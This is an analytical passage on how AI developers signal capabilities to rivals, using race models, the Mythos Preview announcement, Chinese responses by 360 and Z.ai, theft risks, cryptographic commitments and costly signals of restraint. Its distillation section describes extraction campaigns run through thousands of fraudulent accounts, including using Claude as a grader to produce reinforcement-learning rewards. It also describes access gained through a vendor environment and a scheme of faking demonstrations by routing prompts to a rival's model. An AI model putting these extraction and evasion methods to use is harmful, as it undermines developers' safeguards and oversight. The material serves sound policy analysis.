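A holder can't always prevent a race by keeping quiet. Albert Einstein, who had urged the U.S. government to look into atomic weapons, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to develop one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses this remark to show how uncertainty about a rival can drive a race. Germany had sent no signal, and a credible sign of German weakness might have slowed the American program.

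### What race models predict

Often the rival has already started, and the question is whether the signal will make it hurry and cut corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, drawn at random, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is

capability − safety,

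and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its system works with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

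| μ | Enmity *e* | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader takes more risks when a rival is close behind. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the most risks, so the danger is greatest if every team is weak.

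If both sides sent credible signals, the race would move from the fourth column of the table to the fifth. The risk would rise from 33 to 42 percent between bitter enemies (μ = 2) but fall from 56 to 42 percent between milder rivals (μ = 1). Teams are safest when they don't know even their own capabilities, but a holder that has tested its system can't return to that state.

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their version, the chance of winning depends on the gap in performance and on a parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness:

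chance that team 1 wins = e<sup>*m*k₁</sup> / (e<sup>*m*k₁</sup> + e<sup>*m*k₂</sup>),

where k₁ and k₂ are the two teams' performance levels and e is here the mathematical constant. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. In their main example, with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only if *m* is above about 6. At that level, a team with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

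Knowing a rival's position tends to raise the risk of disaster when the rivals are nearly level and small leads decide the race. It lowers the risk when the gap is large enough for the laggard to stop competing, or when luck matters so much that cutting corners gains little. It can also help rivals that would both like to stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their competitors do. If they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition.

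Emery-Xu and colleagues test their predictions against history, with mixed success. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was behind but did not know by how much, and it built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might not have pursued this risky buildup if the Soviets had backed up the boast with proof. That seems doubtful, because the Americans learned the true numbers in 1961 and kept building, reaching more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Fear of being behind therefore can't explain most of the buildup.

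The Soviet Union did offer proof of its progress in space when it launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to the delayed American satellite program, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. It could do this so quickly only because the signal, as with the Soviet bomb, sped up work that was already under way.

Unlike these models, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) lets the leader choose whether to reveal its position. A laboratory that finds a dangerous capability can publish a warning, which helps others defend themselves but also gives a competitor evidence that the laboratory is ahead. In the paper's numerical example, the competitor gains 10 by speeding up if the laboratory has made a major advance and nothing otherwise. Once the danger is confirmed, speeding up also loses it 6 in either case,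 so it speeds up only if it sees at least a 60 percent chance of an advance.

Seventy percent of the laboratories that find such a danger have made the advance, so the competitor would always speed up if every laboratory that found one published a warning. But advanced laboratories have more to lose if the competitor speeds up, so they publish less often. If the benefit of publishing is 4, 18 percent of the advanced laboratories and 28 percent of the others publish. A warning then implies exactly a 60 percent chance of an advance, and the competitor speeds up 61 percent of the time. If the benefit rises to 7, more laboratories publish and the competitor always speeds up.

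A holder that hopes to deter a rival by impressing it has more to gain from publishing. In Ding's model, a larger benefit from publishing leads to more warnings and more pursuit after each one. Ding finds that giving laboratories a confidential way to inform some defenders can cut pursuit after a public warning from 61 to 8 percent, but a confidential report can't deter a rival that never sees it.

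### What Mythos Preview told Chinese developers

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best recent test of the imitation argument, because rivals could read about the model but not use it. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated Chinese reactions from that month, found few observers who loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. A security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an thought the published cases showed that AI could find new flaws without special tools. Anthropic also said that some of the model's hacking skill came from general improvements rather than deliberate training. This suggests to competitors not only that the capability is possible, but also that better general models will be better at hacking.

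In 2016 DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for programs that find, exploit and repair software flaws. CSET's *Robot Hacking Games* describes how China held the first of its own contests the following year. This looks like an earlier case of imitation, but it also means that Chinese teams had been working on automating this work for nearly a decade before Mythos Preview.

Many Chinese commentators saw the news mainly as a reason for urgency. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China pointed out that Project Glasswing excluded Chinese companies, so these companies would have to rely on their own efforts and the gap might widen.

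Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, went further in a conference speech in Beijing on June 24. Sina's transcript, *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026), gives the speech's subtitle as a demand that China have its own Mythos. Zhou warned that Americans could scan Chinese systems for flaws while China could not even look at the model. He took a recent U.S. order suspending foreign access to Anthropic's newest models as proof that Washington considered them a strategic capability. The restriction had become a signal too, possibly a more believable one than Anthropic's own statements, because it made an American company lose customers.

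Zhou also cited deterrence as a reason to imitate. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* quotes him as saying that there had been no nuclear war because both sides had the weapons, and that China needed an equivalent deterrent. A holder that describes its model as a strategic weapon gives its rivals the same argument. But Zhou was launching products that day, so his urgency was partly a sales pitch.

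### 360's claims

One of those products, Tulongfeng, searches for software flaws automatically, and Zhou called it China's version of Mythos. According to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a Reuters report, 360 said the tool had found 3,432 flaws and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, about 3 percent. Reuters could not verify the numbers. Zhou conceded that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 percent behind in basic capability, but said 360 made up for this by combining models with human expertise and databases of known flaws.

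The company had made similar claims earlier. Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) reported on April 24 that 360 had "in recent months" announced an AI agent that had found close to 1,000 flaws. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* gives the same number. Both articles rely on a post by Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich who was analyzing 360's own claims, so they don't independently confirm the number. OODA Loop adds that experts thought the system sped up separate stages of the research. Benincasa believed the underlying capability was maturing even if the company had exaggerated.

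Anthropic had announced its model only 17 days before the first of these articles, so 360 probably didn't build the original agent in response. The company seems to have imitated Anthropic most clearly afterward, in how it presented and distributed its technology. It gave the new tool a Mythos label and founded an alliance that resembles Project Glasswing. TMTPost's *周鸿祎：AI对网络安全形成降维打击，360发布“中国版Mythos”* (2026) reports that Chinese technology suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure would get access first.

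### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

The Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026 for anyone to download. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* summarizes a Wall Street Journal article in which security researchers said the model matched the latest American ones at finding bugs but lagged in other tasks. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, attributes the headlines about GLM-5.2 matching Anthropic's Mythos to that article and to a benchmark by Semgrep, a company that sells tools for checking code. A second company, Graphistry, tested the model too. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* concludes that the two companies' tests support a narrow claim about assisted security analysis. The tests do not show that GLM-5.2 equals Anthropic's restricted models at writing exploits or finding unknown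 flaws on its own.

The U.S. government ran a broader set of tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives these scores in percent:

| Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws in a browser component | 21.4 | 57.2 | 40.7 |
| Hard capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
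| PhD-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 95.5 |

CAISI's results don't contradict Semgrep's. In the exploitation test, CAISI gave the models the flaw and its repair, so it measured whether they could turn a flaw into an attack, not whether they could spot one. GLM-5.2 may be nearly as good at spotting flaws and still be much worse at using them. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores, which might reassure a Chinese reader who distrusts an American agency's ranking.

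Z.ai released GLM-5.2 ten weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Ten weeks is too short to plan, train and test a large model from scratch, although Z.ai could have adjusted the last stage of training. Z.ai also published no hacking scores for the model, which suggests that it did not intend the model as a response to Mythos Preview.

A signal did prompt a rival to imitate in August, in the case of Z.ai's model GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. The company delayed the public download by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent at finding known flaws, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 83.8 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. A lead of less than one point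 in a developer's own test is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is better at this. GLM-5.3 trailed the best American models at exploiting flaws.

The change of emphasis between June and August is probably the best evidence of imitation in this episode. But customers had praised GLM-5.2 for security work in the meantime, so Z.ai also had a commercial reason to train its next model for that work.

### What rivals would have done anyway

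Suppose 80 of 100 rivals would build a capability within a year without a signal, and 95 would do so after one. The signal then caused 15 of the 95 programs, or 16 percent. If only 20 rivals would have built the capability anyway, the signal caused 75 of the 95, or 79 percent. An observer who sees only the 95 programs can't tell which case applies, and might attribute all of them to the signal.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 suggests that the leading American developers were closer to the first case. OpenAI released it within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement, and it matched the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated corporate network. In CAISI's tests, it was slightly better at capture-the-flag challenges and clearly worse at exploiting known flaws. OpenAI could not have trained such a model in response to the announcement, so the two companies must have been making similar progress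 at the same time.

Anthropic's announcement could still have affected OpenAI's plans in smaller ways. Shortly afterward, OpenAI expanded a program that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools, but Ding notes that the program had been running since February. Ding concludes that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

There is better evidence that OpenAI reacts to news of progress elsewhere. OpenAI says it began targeting the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing a rumor that someone else had made a breakthrough. Anyone can start a rumor without having the capability, but this one was enough to prompt OpenAI because it already had a suitable model and only had to direct it at the problem. A developer of similar strength to its rival can sometimes imitate it by redirecting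 existing agents for a few days.

Weaker rivals need longer to catch up. In April, Anthropic's chief executive suggested that Chinese developers and makers of freely downloadable models could match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, according to OODA Loop. Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, expected a Chinese model of that class before the first quarter of 2027. These forecasts may only extend existing trends, so a Chinese model that arrived on schedule would be weak evidence about the effect of the announcement.

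An investigator would first need dates to distinguish imitation from work already under way. Ding recommends comparing a competitor's actions with its earlier plans for computing and deployment, and separating faster research from wider access for defenders. If a company approved a budget increase or a new training run after April 7, and its documents mentioned Mythos, that would be strong evidence of imitation. An approval from January would rule out the signal as the original cause, though the company might still have sped up the work later in response to it.

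Where such records are secret, test results can help. If the announcement prompted imitation, Chinese models' progress in hacking should have sped up after April relative to their progress in unrelated subjects. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as an American model from February 2026 and about as good overall as one from December 2025. It was therefore about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Imitation would produce a smaller gap in hacking, but Z.ai's emphasis on programming could also explain it, because programming skill helps with hacking. The same comparison for Z.ai's models from before April would show whether the difference was new.

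An investigator could also look for choices that a rival would be unlikely to make on its own. One example is staged access for security partners, which both 360 and Z.ai adopted after Project Glasswing. Similar technology is weaker evidence of imitation, because developers with the same published research and similar chips often arrive at the same methods.

### When a visible lead discourages rivals

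News of a capability can also deter a rival. In the earlier example, the demonstration raised the rival's estimate of the chance of feasibility to 0.9. Suppose it also convinced the rival that the holder was far ahead, so that success in second place would be worth only 40. The program's expected value would then be 0.9 × 40 − 40 = −4, and the rival would stay out even though it thought the capability was very likely feasible.

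Companies may publish their progress to drive out risk-averse competitors, which *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists among the possible motives for disclosure. Ding's result also reverses if nobody can catch the leader, because news of its progress then makes further investment less attractive. For technologies that are dangerous to use, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up.

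Between bitter rivals, falling behind may have the opposite effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model in which a wider gap makes a race riskier when enmity is high, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency in its title. A state may also value second place more than a company does, because a deterrent can still protect a country that gets it late, while a late product may find no customers.

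Some Chinese observers found the lead discouraging. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, argued in April that expecting other companies to catch up soon was an illusion. Once the best models were no longer on sale, weaker developers could not copy their outputs or easily find out how they worked. Pukar Hamal, who runs the American company SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China also lacked the advanced chips and data it would need (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*).

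But neither 360 nor Z.ai gave up. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, estimated in June that the American lead was only six to nine months. With a lead that short, second place is probably still worth something. Zhou accepted that Chinese models were behind and concluded that China could not wait for better ones. 360 built a system around weaker models instead of trying to match Anthropic's model directly. A rival that can't copy the holder's method may still look for a cheaper way to do the same job.

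## Whether a signal leaks the capability

A rival can also get a capability by taking it from the holder. The most complete theft is of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. A rival could instead learn the training method, or collect enough of the model's outputs to train its own model. Even if it gets none of these, it may learn that the holder has something worth stealing.

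### What each signal exposes

Anyone who has the weights has the whole capability and can remove its safeguards. A holder can send every signal described so far without giving up the weights, but some signals make them easier to steal. Showing off a data center tells a thief where the weights could be, and a thief might get in through any partner or evaluator with access.

A rival can learn little about the training method from an announcement or a list of scores, but more from a detailed account of how the holder got a result. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report to guard against this kind of leak. A rival that learns the method still needs chips, data and time to use it.

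Signals differ greatly in how many outputs they reveal. Publishing a proof reveals one, but selling access lets customers, including rivals who hide their identity, request millions.

| Signal | Weights | Training method | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement or deliberate ambiguity | No | No | No |
| Published results | No | A little | A few |
| Visible data center | Possible location | No | No |
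| Closed test by an outsider | No, if the holder runs the model | A little | Only to the evaluator |
| Access for partners | More systems to guard | A little | Many, to the partners |
| Public sale of access | More systems to guard | A little | Millions |

All of these signals can make the holder a target, because a rival that believes the holder has the capability has more reason to try to steal it. Suppose an attempted theft costs a rival 5 and works 10 percent of the time, and the model would be worth 100 to the rival. If the rival thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the holder has the model, its expected gain from an attempt is 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't try. After the public test in the earlier example, the rival's estimate rises to 0.66 and its expected gain to 6.6, so it attempts the theft.

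Theft becomes worthwhile once the rival believes with probability 0.5 that the model exists, and the threat in that example deters the rival from 0.42 upward. Only a signal that leaves the rival's belief between 0.42 and 0.5 would deter it without making theft worthwhile. Better security widens this range. If theft worked less than 5 percent of the time, it would not be worthwhile even for a rival that was certain the model existed.

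### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many prompts, records the answers, and trains the student to give a high probability to each token in those answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that the teacher wrote the text.

A developer that distills its own model can use more than the model's text. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, mentions training on the teacher's internal activations, and some techniques use the probabilities the teacher gave to different words. An outsider usually sees only the finished answers, but can use them as more than examples to imitate. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of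 criteria, which produces rewards for reinforcement learning.

Distillation requires access to the teacher model, so a company that has read only Mythos Preview's test scores has nothing to train on. But it doesn't require the model's weights, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) warns that distillation gets around the defenses American companies have built to protect their weights.

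A company that sells access can't close this route completely. The policy researcher Helen Toner told a U.S. Senate committee in April that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use (Toner, 2026). A holder that keeps its strongest model to itself avoids the problem for that model, but not for the weaker ones it sells.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, request details and, in some cases, information from other firms. Some of the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

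These are plausible grounds, but Anthropic described the evidence without publishing records that outsiders could check. It also has a stake in the claim, because it cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict chip exports to China. The number of exchanges measures how much the companies took but doesn't establish how much their models improved as a result.

In a letter in June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest campaign it had yet seen to extract Claude's responses. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than an ordinary customer might make, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

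Accusations of distillation multiplied in September. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in a joint advisory (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The agencies dated the practice to "at least late 2024" and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories the same week. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had done this (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

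The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and none of the four companies in the advisory immediately answered the Associated Press. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the charges lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry added in September that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use.

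Moonshot employee Randy Xian gave a more specific answer in July, after a White House adviser accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make its Kimi K3 model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his joke that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, between Fable's release on July 1 and K3's on July 15. But Anthropic had first released Fable 5 on June 9, and the roughly five weeks before K3's release might have been enough for Moonshot to use Fable's outputs in the last stage of training. Moonshot could also have distilled older Claude models for months.

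Some evidence comes from outside the companies and governments involved. Eight researchers from seven institutions published a paper suggesting that Moonshot may have obtained hidden reasoning from leading American models, according to The Stack. The paper also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic's September report also accused the two companies of forwarding their customers' prompts to Claude and passing off the answers as their own. If a company can do that, it can also fake a demonstration by sending the questions to a competitor's model. An evaluator can prevent this by running the model on computers with no outside connection.

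### Did the Mythos announcement lead to distillation?

The Alibaba campaign began 15 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Anthropic's letter also described distillation as a way for China to reach Mythos-level capabilities sooner. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* predicted that the announcement would raise the stakes for Chinese companies, which would try to keep up through distillation or any other means.

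But American officials say the practice started more than a year before the announcement, and the targets were models already on sale, so the announcement at most made an existing practice more urgent. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes an Alibaba operation of 151 million exchanges aimed at Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

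New products seem to attract copying much more directly than announcements do. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. It could not have done this if Anthropic had only announced the model.

Kimi K3's test results suggest that withholding outputs keeps a capability from leaking, at least for a time. The Decoder reports that K3 trails the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws, although it could match them on standard benchmarks. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a student model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of advanced hacking. AISI switched off such safeguards to test the American models, so it measured abilities that customers could hardly reach. The gap may also exist because Moonshot gave hacking a low priority.

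Z.ai instead acquired the skill by training GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, and by late September Anthropic was warning that the model rivaled Mythos at hacking, as Ruberry notes. Blocking outputs can stop a rival from copying an ability, but the rival may still develop it independently.

### The document exposure and the unauthorized access

Outsiders learned about Mythos before Anthropic announced it. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on March 26 that Anthropic had left a draft blog post in a publicly searchable store of files. The draft called Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" and far ahead of any other model in hacking skill. It also said the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

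The store held close to 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic blamed human error and removed public access after Fortune contacted it. Nolan's *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026), a companion article, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the material did not involve "our core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data, or security architecture". The exposure therefore gave rivals no weights or outputs, but it revealed that the model existed and roughly what it could do, 12 days before Anthropic planned to say much the same.

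The exposure came before the announcement, so the announcement can't have caused it, although preparing the announcement produced the draft. A deliberate leak also seems unlikely, because the files included plans for a private retreat for European executives and an image whose title described an employee's parental leave. Five days later the company made another mistake, with no apparent connection to a signal, when it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*).

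The unauthorized access is harder to separate from the announcement. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone further.

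Several things that made the access possible were unrelated to the announcement. Fortune (2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group also relied on information from an earlier leak at another company. Doyle (2026), in *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic’s restricted Claude Mythos model*, adds that the group was already known for seeking information about unreleased models. These people would probably have looked for Mythos without the announcement, and they could have read about it in March.

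Still, access on the day of the announcement is unlikely to be a coincidence. The announcement may have prompted the group to try, or Anthropic may have opened the model to more outside systems that day. Access logs could help settle this. Failed attempts from before March 26 would show that the group didn't need publicity. If the attempts began only on April 7, the announcement or the wider access probably prompted them.

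Nothing in the reports suggests that the group obtained the weights. It could collect outputs, but a few people typing by hand would not get many. Five people each sending 200 prompts a day for two weeks would collect 14,000 exchanges, less than a tenth of DeepSeek's alleged total. A state that gained access the same way could automate the work and would be more likely to stay quiet about it.

### Proving a capability while revealing little

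A holder can let a trusted outsider test the model in a closed setting and publish only the scores, as Anthropic did with AISI, so that rivals do not see the outputs. One evaluator is also easier to secure than a large group of partners. If each organization with access had an independent 1 percent chance of a lapse each year, the yearly chance of at least one lapse would be 1 percent for a single evaluator and 39 percent for 50 partners.

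A holder can also publish results that outsiders can check, without explaining how it got them. If the results are software flaws, outsiders can check whether they were repaired, because maintainers have little reason to fix a flaw that doesn't exist. Anthropic's public dashboard shows 629 repairs of flaws that its models found and the company reported to maintainers, up from 97 in May.

The dashboard partly addresses an early criticism from flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, which complained that the model's system card contained no count of new flaws. The claim of thousands appeared only in the Project Glasswing announcement and in Anthropic's technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The repairs confirm hundreds of flaws, not thousands, and the newer count includes flaws found by other Claude models.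 Anthropic says it has reported only some of what its models found, because people have to review each finding first.

Until maintainers repair a flaw, publishing it would help attackers. A cryptographic commitment lets a developer fix what it knows now and reveal it later. The method uses a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. With the standard function SHA3-256, for example, the three letters "abc" give a string of 64 characters that begins 3a985da7. Anyone can compute the string from the document, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string or to find a second document that gives the same one. The developer proceeds as follows:

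1. It describes the flaw in a document *m* and picks a long random string *r*.
2. It publishes the hash *c* = H(*r*, *m*) and keeps *r* and *m* secret.
3. After the repair, it publishes *r* and *m*.
4. Anyone can compute H(*r*, *m*) and check that it equals *c*.

If the two hashes match, the developer must have had the document when it published the hash. The document can't have changed since, provided someone else kept a dated copy of the hash. Without the random string, an attacker who suspected one of a million possible flaws could hash a short description of each and look for a match.

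Anthropic uses such hashes for flaws that are not yet public. Its dashboard includes a ledger of hash commitments, and in May Anthropic said the ledger covered every reported flaw still inside the disclosure window, the period when maintainers can fix a flaw before its details are published.

A hash is evidence only once the developer reveals the document behind it, because a developer could hash a page of nonsense. Even then, the developer may have chosen selectively which documents to reveal. With 1,024 hashes, it could cover every possible outcome of ten coin tosses, reveal only the correct one and appear to have predicted them all. A complete public ledger makes this harder, because outsiders can count the entries that the developer never reveals. They still can't tell from a hash whether a model or a person found the flaw.

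None of these methods proves the breakout time, but a variation could test part of it. An evaluator could send the holder a thousand new problems without warning and demand hashes of the answers within an hour. If the answers later proved correct, the evaluator would know that a capable system had been running at that scale. But the holder might still need weeks to get approval for a deployment, connect the system to its targets or make it work against a defended network.

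### Where checking and copying separate

A detailed claim is easier for rivals to check, but often easier for them to exploit too. A developer can let rivals check a claim without helping them exploit it when checking it requires different information from copying the capability. For example, a mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how the developer trained the model, and a software maintainer can confirm a flaw without exploiting it. Delaying publication of a flaw's details also helps, because they are much less useful to attackers once users have installed the repair.

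Checking a capability also takes far less data than copying it. About 385 independent attempts are enough to estimate a success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. The smallest copying campaign Anthropic described in February involved nearly 400 times as many exchanges. An evaluator can therefore measure a model's success rate without giving a rival much to train on, even if every answer later leaks.

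This advantage shrinks for autonomous work. Each of AISI's attempts on its simulated networks could use 100 million tokens, so complete records of ten attempts might contain a billion, although the model would have read much of that text, not written it. These records would be the best evidence that a model acted without human help, but they would also show its step-by-step reasoning and tool use, which Anthropic says the distillers wanted most. A holder can show the full records to an evaluator and publish only the number of steps completed, as AISI did.

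The conflict is sharpest for claims about the training method and the breakout time. A developer that says it has found a much more efficient way to train models can hardly prove it without letting someone examine the method. To prove a short breakout time, a holder would have to rehearse the deployment in front of witnesses. They would see which data centers, staff and approvals the deployment depends on, and a rival that learned these details would know what to sabotage.

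## Reassuring rivals that the capability will stay unused

A threat to deploy works only if the rival expects to be better off holding back. In the earlier example, this meant the rival had to put the chance of unprovoked use at no more than about 22 percent. That example let the rival only attack or wait, but a real rival can also try to destroy the capability first, and it has less to lose by trying if it is surer that the holder will deploy anyway.

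### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling" them. Such AI might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way against every rival indefinitely. Nobody knows whether such an advantage is possible, but a country that fears a rival will gain one may start a war to prevent it.

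Two problems weaken any promise of this kind. The power shift problem is that the promise has to hold after AI has made the country much stronger. A penalty that looks enormous to a country today may be trivial once AI has made its economy many times larger. The type shift problem is that intentions can change. A new government may want different things, and the old one may become more aggressive once dominance is possible.

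Patell and Guest put the type shift problem into a simple model. A preventive war costs the rival *c*, and trampling costs it a larger amount, *V*. The rival believes that the other country is peaceful now but will turn aggressive, and use its advantage, with probability *p*. It refrains from war only if

*p* ≤ *c* / *V*.

If the rival would lose 20 units of value from war and 100 from being trampled, it accepts up to a 20 percent risk of being trampled. That limit falls to 2 percent if it would lose 1,000 from being trampled.

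Reassurance is easier when the rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, doubts that the United States will get one, or expects to catch up within a few years. A moderately believable promise may then be enough to prevent a war.

### Four kinds of cost

Patell and Guest consider the same four kinds of costly signal that CSET applied to AI in 2023:

| Kind of cost | When the holder pays | AI example | Does it discourage breaking the promise? |
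|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty when using AI | Yes, if the penalty exceeds the gain |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Building large facilities for testing AI | No |
| Installment | Over time, whatever it does later | Continuously accounting for the use of chips in data centers | No |
| Reducible | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Placing chips in another country's custody | Yes, if the loss exceeds the gain |

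Suppose an aggressive country would gain 50 by trampling a rival. If it has already spent 30 on test facilities, it ends up with 20 if it tramples the rival and −30 if it doesn't, so trampling is still better by 50. A penalty of 30 that applies only if it breaks its promise would still leave it 20 better off trampling, but a penalty of 60 would leave it 10 worse off.

Sunk costs don't reveal intentions either. A country that lacks the capability has more trouble passing a demanding test than one that has it, but an aggressive country can build test facilities as cheaply as a peaceful one. It also has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war, since it plans to use its advantage later, so it will spend at least as much as a peaceful country would. A large enough penalty for breaking the promise can reassure the rival without revealing which kind of country it faces, because both kinds will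 make the promise and keep it.

A large enough penalty is hard to find. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if their country benefits, and other governments may be unable to punish a country that dominates them. Patell and Guest therefore doubt that reputation alone is enough and find reducible costs more promising. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive United States might try to recover them by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

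### What carries over to a system held back

Patell and Guest write about a state that has powerful AI and promises never to trample anyone with it. The holder of a latent capability instead promises not to use its system as long as the rival refrains from a hostile act.

The result on sunk costs also applies here. So does the type shift problem, since a new president or chief executive can deploy what a predecessor held back. The power shift problem is milder for a system that would give its holder an advantage but not dominance. Other countries could still respond to deployment with sanctions or retaliation, and a feasible penalty may exceed the holder's gain.

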